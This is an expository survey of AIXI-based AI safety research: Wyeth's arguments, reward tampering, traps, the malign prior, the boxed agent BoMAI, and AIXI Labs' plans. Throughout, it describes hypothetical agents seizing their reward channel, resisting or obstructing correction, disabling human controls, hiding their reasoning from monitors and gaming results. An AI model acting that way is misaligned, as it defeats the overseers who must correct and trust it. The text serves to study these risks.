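AIXI combines a predictor that learns with a search for the actions that bring the most reward. In *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, Wyeth finds a similar combination in current AI. Companies first pretrain a network to predict text, then train it further with rewards. Anyone running the network can read its probabilities for the next word, but the reasons for them are hard to find among billions of numbers, and Wyeth thinks interpretability research misses most of what goes on inside. He adds that self-improvement so far looks more like faster software engineering than like a program rewriting itself, which makes some older objections to AIXI less pressing.

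The resemblance is weaker on the side of action. Reward training gives a network a policy, and there is no separate search for people to inspect. Wyeth concedes that UAI may therefore overestimate how much of a model people can reach. He compares it with other approaches to safety on exactly this point:

| Approach | What it assumes people can reach | Wyeth's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal incentives: drawing the agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects | In practice, the agent's own picture of what causes what | Risks an illusion of control over what a superintelligence believes and wants |
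| Assistance games: the AI infers and serves a person's goals | A clear line between the person and the AI | Hides the problem of saying what the person is, in a world that contains both |
| Debate: AIs argue before a weaker judge | Only the incentives | Clear about its assumptions, but doesn't deal with goals that generalise badly |
| Singular learning theory: how structure forms in a network during training | Microscopic detail | Perhaps "too zoomed in", since nobody knows which generalisations to select |
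| Natural latents: finding the concepts a model uses | Little at first, more as the research succeeds | A good strategy, but progress will be hard |
| UAI | An opaque predictor, and a goal that the agent plans for | Close to current systems, except for the planning |

Even someone who doubts AIXI can use the comparison to see what each approach would need in order to help. For UAI to help, engineers would have to build agents that expose their predictions and actually pursue the reward signal. Wyeth thinks safety researchers should prepare for such breakthroughs, which seem more achievable to him than finding an object labelled "human values" inside a network.

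*Glass box learners want to be black box* (May 2025) argues against relying on another way to avoid opaque networks, which is to write an intelligent program clearly enough for people to read. Wyeth thinks a fairly short program for intelligence is possible, but that it would become unreadable as it learned. Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. The code that trains a language model is short, but the trained model that people deploy is enormously complicated. Learning also compresses information, and fully compressed data looks like noise.

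One commenter argued that an intelligent program must either contain facts such as "tyres are usually black" in its source code or learn them, as GPT-3 did. Including them all would make the code hopelessly long. Another commenter thought a well-understood design could at least rule out particular failures. Wyeth concludes that safety depends on what a system optimises, and that a short program doesn't necessarily make this easier to determine. Pretraining, for example, has a very simple objective, predicting the next word, but the network it produces may be optimising something else.

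### An agent without a world model

AIXI has an explicit model of its environment, while most practical RL methods learn directly which actions pay off. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reduce this difference with an agent called AIQI. It doesn't predict what it will see. It predicts how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps if it takes a certain action now and then carries on as usual:

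$$\hat{Q}(h,a) = \sum_{z} z\,\psi(z \mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the action, $z$ is a possible total of discounted reward, and $\psi(z \mid h,a)$ is the probability AIQI gives to that total. As in Solomonoff induction, $\psi$ is a weighted mixture of many predictors. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random. The true total for a step isn't known until later rewards arrive, so AIQI adds totals to its record at intervals long enough to include those rewards.

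Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible in every environment its predictors cover. For small margins, an earlier theorem rules out this guarantee for any agent that never acts at random, including AIXI. But "best possible" means best from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that fell into a trap, a situation it can't recover from, could still meet the guarantee.

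The proof also shows, without the assumption that Wyeth had criticised, that Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own later actions, comes close to optimal if it sometimes explores at random. Both results still require the agent's hypotheses to cover its own behaviour. Reflective oracles make this possible, but no computer can run one.

AIQI does worse than AIXI when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose its record comes from a footballer who loses the ball every time he gets it. AIXI would learn the rules from this and plan to score. AIQI would learn that having the ball never leads to a goal and might avoid it, because it estimates outcomes as if play will go on as before. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail this way even with an unlimited record.

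Their work weakens the objection that a trained network can't resemble a universal agent because it has no explicit world model. It doesn't show whether networks trained with today's methods do resemble universal agents.

### Do trained agents converge towards AIXI?

When AIXI Labs announced its belief that long-horizon RL agents converge towards some version of AIXI, it admitted uncertainty about both the path and how close the match would be. It listed several open questions:

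- how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve
- how limits on computing power and model size affect a network's preference for simple explanations
- how an ideal predictor should rescale Solomonoff's probabilities so that they add up to one
- whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff induction

A commenter found it plausible that someone could define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that systems trained with popular methods are such a series. Developers mostly pretrain a model and then reward it over short episodes, and the commenter expects this to persist because people can judge short episodes more easily.

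The main evidence for convergence is in the position paper by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland. (Ebtekar and Hutter form the core team of AIXI Labs with Wyeth.) The paper starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that data alone can't determine how a learner should generalise. Suppose a function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and you learn that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. But the rule $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the data equally well and sends 0 to 9. Among all the functions that fit, each possible answer is equally common. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because applying it to a new problem requires the same kind of guess.

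A learner therefore needs some preference that doesn't come from the data. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for programs that are short given everything the learner already has access to, such as code libraries and the internet. Call this background information $q$. They prove that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p : x) + \text{constant}$$

$L$ measures how badly a predictor does on the data $x$. $M^q$ is Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$, $\mu_p$ is any other predictor, with code $p$, and $MI^q(p:x)$ is the information about $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ doesn't. So $\mu_p$ can do much better than $M^q$ only if its code already contains information about $x$ that $q$ lacks.

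That makes universal induction a good standard for prediction, but it doesn't show that neural networks come near it. For evidence that they do, the paper relies mostly on other people's results. One theorem shows that in wide networks with random weights, a disproportionate share of the possible weights produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute, and narrow networks are related to short programs. Other researchers trained a network on the output of random programs, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain this success, since by the no-free-lunch argument the network could have done anything on new inputs. They conclude that some of the preference for short programs must come from the network and the way it learns, but leave open whether that preference extends to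 all short programs and what it means for practical training.

*From SLT to AIT* (2025) adds a bound on neural networks' prediction error that also covers data unlike the training data. The bound applies to Bayesian learning, though, which is not how companies train networks.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its title contrasts capturing statistical patterns with finding the program that generates the data. For example, the digits of π pass standard statistical tests for randomness, but a short program can print them.

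The evidence makes it reasonable to think that networks have some bias toward simple programs, but all of it is about prediction. AIXI also chooses actions to maximize reward, and a system could predict almost perfectly while pursuing a different goal.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

This is the problem of inner alignment: whether a trained system pursues its training objective or something else. A sympathetic commenter on Wyeth's March 2026 post called AIXI "blind" to it, because in that model the agent already has whatever goal its designers chose. Wyeth agreed that this seems to be a major obstacle, but suggested that AIXI has a version of the problem. AIXI has to learn where its rewards come from. If its prior gives too much weight to a bizarre hypothesis about their source, it may never learn the true one, and from the outside it would look like an agent with the wrong goal. Michael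 Cohen, who has spent most of his career on safety for AIXI-like agents, added that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the best-known case against treating trained systems as reward maximisers. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward in theory. But he argues that in deep RL, reward shapes the network, and the network need not come to value it. If developers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever computations led it to notice rubbish, go to it and put it away. The robot may end up caring about rubbish, or about nothing in particular, without thinking about reward.

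Wyeth replies that training is changing. Systems that keep learning during tasks lasting weeks would probably get many reward-based updates along the way, and developers might also show them their rewards directly. A competent system could then tell how well it was doing, and reward would be what training pushed it to seek across a huge range of tasks. Wyeth still sees three ways in which it might end up pursuing something else:

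- **Deployment differs from training.** Rewards no longer update the system in the same way, so what it learned to optimise stops making sense.
- **The system reconsiders.** As it becomes superintelligent, it thinks about itself in a new way and stops caring about reward. It goes on earning reward to avoid being changed, and acts against people when it gets the chance.
- **It never cared about reward.** It learned to pursue a substitute that matched reward closely until something changed, such as the year or a very strange prompt.

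Talking with Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the last two, especially the substitute goal. He argues that neural networks are dangerous only because they generalise well, and a network that generalises well should generalise its pursuit of reward too. If a new year could upset its goals, it should also be able to upset its abilities. He is unsure about this, and says his remaining confusion is about embeddedness.

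Training affects goals and abilities differently, but the argument treats them alike. A wrong belief about the world tends to make a system fail at its tasks, so training corrects it, but training has no error to correct when a substitute goal has always matched reward. "Pursue reward" and "pursue the substitute" then fit the training data equally well, like the two functions that agree on 4, 8 and 11. Which one a network learns depends on its built-in biases, and nobody has shown that these favour reward.

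Alex Meinke, a safety researcher, distinguishes taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for that. Only the second would make a system a reward-seeker in AIXI's sense, so high scores alone can't show whether a system is one.

Wyeth's forecasting record is another reason for caution. In an earlier post, which he no longer endorses, he argued that language models lacked some of the distinct functions that make up intelligence, and that adding them would probably take decades. In the July 2026 announcement, he admits that this model of their limitations "has overall not paid rent in correct predictions". This failure was one reason he came to think superintelligence may arrive quite soon and turned from curiosity-driven agent foundations to direct work on safety.

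## What does AIXI clarify about alignment?

Even if trained systems never resemble AIXI, the model could help people say exactly why alignment is hard. Wyeth attempts this in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (May 2026). Other researchers have listed many separate difficulties, but so many different alignment proposals have failed that he suspects a common cause.

He starts with a solution that would work if people had the technology. Scan someone's brain, run the scan on a computer, and let it pause its surroundings whenever it needs more time to think. The resulting machine has that person's preferences and can outthink the original. But brain scanning is decades behind AI, so a machine will have to learn what a scan would have copied. From there the argument goes:

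1. Nobody can write down the relation "this machine serves this person" precisely enough to build it in before training. There is no formula for a particular human being, and with a shortcut such as "obey whoever uses this terminal", the machine could seize the terminal and become its own master.
2. The machine therefore has to learn the relation, and studying records probably won't be enough. People want different things in different circumstances, and the machine has to learn how to act in all of them, so it must try things and see what happens.
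3. What it learns will contain mistakes. A cat detector that learned from indoor phone pictures probably won't work on a drone. Engineers normally deploy such a system, see what goes wrong and repair it.
4. A machine competent enough to learn about people by interacting with them can already interfere with the repairs.

Wyeth concludes that competent agents tend to obstruct the corrections their training depends on, which can make ordinary learning errors permanent. He thinks an agent has to become competent before it learns to care what its makers want, and may start resisting correction in the meantime. This is his answer to the common objection that a machine smart enough to resist correction would also know what its makers want.

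The second step looks weakest. Language models learn a lot about human preferences from text before they ever act, which is more than the argument seems to allow for. Wyeth suspects that coming to care about someone's preferences also takes interaction, but he doesn't prove it. He wanted to end with an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety, but says this needs further research. One commenter thought there were several core problems.

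Wyeth also considers ways around the obstacle. A system that only predicts is less likely to interfere with its training, but also less useful. Developers could try to read an agent's thoughts, but a misaligned agent has a reason to make them unreadable. If the developers catch it doing so, they can only go back to an earlier version and hope that the next run turns out differently. They could also reward both good reasoning and good results, but he expects this to encourage the agent to make its thoughts look virtuous while still gaming the results.

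### Permanent mistakes

According to AIXI Labs, textbook RL can't express this problem because it assumes that environments are "ergodic", which roughly means that the agent can always get back to where it was, whatever it has done. Trial and error is then safe, since the harm from any mistake is temporary. AIXI's environments don't have to be ergodic, so they can contain traps.

An agent that acts for 100 steps illustrates the difference. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. There is also a lever, and the agent assigns probability 0.2 to it giving 1 per step forever and 0.8 to it giving 0 forever. The table gives the total reward the agent expects from each plan, first with these probabilities and then with the two swapped.

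| Plan | Lever is good with probability 0.2 | Lever is good with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 50 | 50 |
| Pull the lever, with no way back | 20 | 80 |
| Pull the lever, and go back if it pays 0 | 59.6 | 89.9 |

If there is a way back, the agent should pull the lever unless it thinks the chance of a good lever is below about 1%, and a single pull is enough for it to find out which kind it is. If there is no way back, the decision depends entirely on the prior. With the original probabilities, the agent never pulls. It also never learns which hypothesis is true, because both predict the same 0.5 from the safe action. With the probabilities swapped, it pulls at once, even if the lever is a trap. Changing the relative lengths of the two hypotheses' programs by four bits is enough to swap the probabilities, and switching to another programming language might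 easily do that.

The dogmatic prior exploits the same weakness. To build it, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and replace the usual mixture $\xi$ with

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\nu$ behaves like $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$, and then gives reward 0 forever. Until then the two make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\nu$ has 10/11 of the weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 1/11 of the maximum, and the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so.

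For example, if $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI with this prior does worse than random guessing. A computer that produces such a prior is unnatural, but it can be hard to rule out with a simple test. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the computer needs at most four extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary computer.

Leike and Hutter note that an agent that maximizes only its next reward is immune to the threat. In textbook ergodic environments, a Bayesian agent that plans further and further ahead is also immune in the long run. In general environments, designers can add extra exploration, as in an agent called BayesExp, which comes close to the best possible reward on average whichever universal computer they choose. But BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Like Kim and Lee's AIQI, it could also meet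 its standard while stuck in a trap.

Wyeth replies that an agent is right to avoid exploration it considers too risky. This applies to the first version of the lever. An agent that expects 20 from pulling the lever and 50 from leaving it alone should leave it alone, and people who know better can show it a record of what the lever does. The reply doesn't address the second version, which is the worse failure for safety because the agent is in the trap before anyone can show it anything.

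A lever can also be a trap for people but not for the agent. Suppose pulling it disables the controls people use to correct the agent, and really does give the agent a reward of 1 forever. The agent's beliefs are then accurate, and pulling the lever is its best move. Wyeth observes that pain and disgust keep people out of most traps. He expects developers to select AI systems with good instincts for surviving and for being useful while people are in charge, but these instincts would not necessarily protect anyone else.

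### Could the prior be hostile?

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that the universal distribution might be "malign". It penalises long programs but not slow ones, so it gives weight to short programs that simulate whole universes. Some of these universes might contain civilisations that want to influence other universes. Wyeth calls one such universe Adversaria and the predicting agent's universe Predictoria. A civilisation in Adversaria could simulate Predictoria many times and change what happens in the simulations just after important decisions. An agent in Predictoria that suspected this might act to please the simulators.

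Wyeth used to think that this hypothesis had to lose because of its length. To predict what an agent will see, a program must describe a universe and locate the agent in it. The Adversaria program seemed to need all of this plus a description of Adversaria. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Wyeth explains that conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, changed this view.

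Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer that somebody built. Its data could come from the inside of a star, so a program needs bits to pick out an intelligent observer. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers, so their simulations already pick out intelligent observers. It isn't clear whether this saves as many bits as describing Adversaria requires.

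Wyeth now sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. Adversaria would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care about universes they can never visit. The agent in Predictoria would also have to work out what those beings want. Each important moment that passes without interference is further evidence against the hypothesis, though the agent's fear might take many years to fade.

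A commenter proposed limiting the length and running time of the programs, which would still keep a bound on the predictor's total error. Another objected that a hypothesis with goals could predict perfectly for any length of time and then make one false prediction when it mattered. In an environment with traps, that one error may do permanent damage. Wyeth has since called the malign prior an unnecessarily complicated example of how bad priors can prevent exploration. That seems right, since the lever example shows the same problem without any simulators.

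### Taking control of the reward

AIXI can also be dangerous when its beliefs are true. Suppose people want an agent to keep a building clean, and an inspector types a score into a computer as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards either by how clean the building is or by what someone types. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, point out that an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this. Such an agent has a reason to take over the keyboard and keep people away from it.

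For AIXI, the second explanation is literally correct. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) expect this explanation to dominate AIXI's beliefs for that reason. If AIXI could then take over the world and give itself the maximum reward, it would. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their conclusion depends on assumptions, and in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers can design agents that avoid those assumptions.

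The 2022 paper considers several candidates: agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, agents that avoid risk, agents that infer a person's goals from behaviour, and "quantilizers", which limit how hard they optimise. It raises concerns about all of them.

The 2021 paper develops a cautious variant of AIXI in detail, called BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it maximizes only the reward from the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. Until then BoMAI can't affect anything outside, and afterwards it has already received all the reward that counts, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

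For some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions, so BoMAI does not have to explore by itself. The probability that the mentor takes over is

$$p = \min(1,\ \eta \cdot IG)$$

where $IG$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain from watching the mentor, about both the world and the mentor's habits, and $\eta$ is a constant. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only so much to learn, and the probability falls towards zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that its hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. With a prior that restricts how much memory its world models can use, and a further assumption that they test empirically, they also prove that it eventually learns that events outside the room can't affect its reward.

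BoMAI would leave the first pull of the lever to a human mentor, who may know what it does. This removes much of the danger of exploration, as long as the mentor knows better than BoMAI. But the safety result holds only "eventually", and nobody can run BoMAI because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. An agent whose goal covers nothing after the operator opens the door is also badly suited to the long, independent projects that make advanced agents attractive. Wyeth finds cautious designs like this promising but thinks more should be possible, because children grow up to be kind without deferring to their parents all their lives.

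### Replacing the reward

Another option is to give AIXI a different goal. In their December 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever $u$ is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press the button eventually, but whichever step it chooses, it would do better to wait one more.

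The designer also has to decide what it means when a hypothesis stops predicting. If it means death, the utility function must assign a value to histories that end. If it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter suggest assuming the worst continuation that the hypothesis allows. The two interpretations give the same result when rewards can be zero but not negative, because the worst continuation then gives no further reward, and neither does death.

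The two interpretations of missing probability can favor different policies in other cases, such as the "perilous" environment. If missing probability means death, always trying for the reward of 2 is worth 2/3, while the safe policy is worth 1. An agent that interprets it as ignorance instead assumes it will keep receiving at least 1 per step, the smallest possible reward in that environment. Always trying for 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. This technical choice can therefore determine whether an agent tries to stay alive.

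Wyeth has said that choosing a utility function that matches human values is more or less the whole alignment problem. AIXI separates that choice from the rest of the design but doesn't solve it. A new utility function may not remove the incentive to cheat, because if it depends on what the agent sees, the agent might still gain by tampering with its cameras.

### The programme of AIXI Labs

One of AIXI Labs' two aims is to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, in the hope that solid evidence for a pause in development arrives sooner. The lab plans to prove limits on what safety methods can guarantee, train deliberately misaligned models, and look for weaknesses in other people's proposals. It says it will also publish results that weaken that case.

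The other aim is to build safeguards. The lab wants to start from Cohen's cautious agents, bring them closer to ideal corrigibility (readiness to let people correct or stop them), and then adapt them to agents based on language models. It thinks success is plausible only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. Even a failed safeguard could be useful, because attacking it might reveal subtler kinds of failure.

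In August 2026, AIXI Labs was advertising for a researcher to help build its capacity for experiments "essentially from scratch". The planned experiments would test whether risk factors the theory predicts, such as deception and power-seeking, appear in language-model agents under realistic conditions. One commenter on the July announcement suggested combining an older approximation of AIXI with a language model that proposes actions and writes reward programs. The lab was already considering much the same idea, called MC-AIXI-LLM.

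### Is AIXI solving the wrong problem?

The commenter who doubted that popular training methods lead towards AIXI also argued that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. Developers use reward to tell a system what they want, but AIXI maximises the reward itself and so ignores what they meant by it. The commenter saw the real problem as an assistance game, in which the AI has to work out a person's goals and serve them. They thought today's methods handle this fairly well, though not perfectly, partly because pretraining may make it easier to predict how a system will generalise.

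The commenter also criticised how the 2022 paper on reward intervention treats assistance games, objecting that it pairs an ideally powerful learner with the crudest possible signals from the human. The commenter added that people learn what others want even though they know that everything they perceive comes through their eyes and ears. The commenter asked for a model in which agents keep improving at assistance games until one of them suddenly stops listening.

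Wyeth had already discussed assistance games in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*. He wrote that they seem to work if the AI reliably recognises the right person as the one it serves, and if that person is perfectly rational or the designers can specify every departure from rationality. He thought that relying on this "sounds doomed". But he conceded much of the criticism, writing that RL may fail to engage with alignment at all because it assumes perfect alignment to the wrong thing, the process that produces the reward. Both sides therefore agree that reward is the wrong goal for a powerful agent, but disagree about whether people can specify a better one well enough for theory to start from it.

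The related complaint that AIXI takes its goal as given is also still partly valid, because Wyeth's comparison between a bad prior and a wrong goal doesn't explain how training gives a network its goals.

Some readers worried that the research could help people build dangerous systems. One called AIXI-like agents "sociopathic" by construction and asked what the lab would do with discoveries that made them more capable. A reply on the lab's behalf said that the lab studies AIXI variants in theory to carry safety arguments over to real systems, and that it would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI. Another reply granted that the worry has some basis, because Shane Legg studied AIXI before co-founding DeepMind and a startup called Q Labs openly wants to build it. It also said that only useless alignment research is completely free of this risk, and that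 engineers usually achieve new capabilities before anyone can explain them.

The lab justifies publishing openly by arguing that superintelligence will probably arrive too soon for its work to speed up capabilities. But its hopes for safeguards depend on superintelligence arriving somewhat later. If there is time for the safeguards to spread, there may also be time for others to use the theory to speed up capabilities.

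Wyeth also conceded, in the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, that the AIXI frame leads him to think less about alignment and more about control. Real systems will match AIXI at best approximately and in the limit, so he can only hope to carry over guarantees that survive a fair amount of error. That much error would probably ruin an attempt to give an AI exactly the right values. He is sceptical of aiming at human values directly, and the closest thing he has to a plan is a corrigible system that keeps asking what people want and does little damage while it gradually learns.
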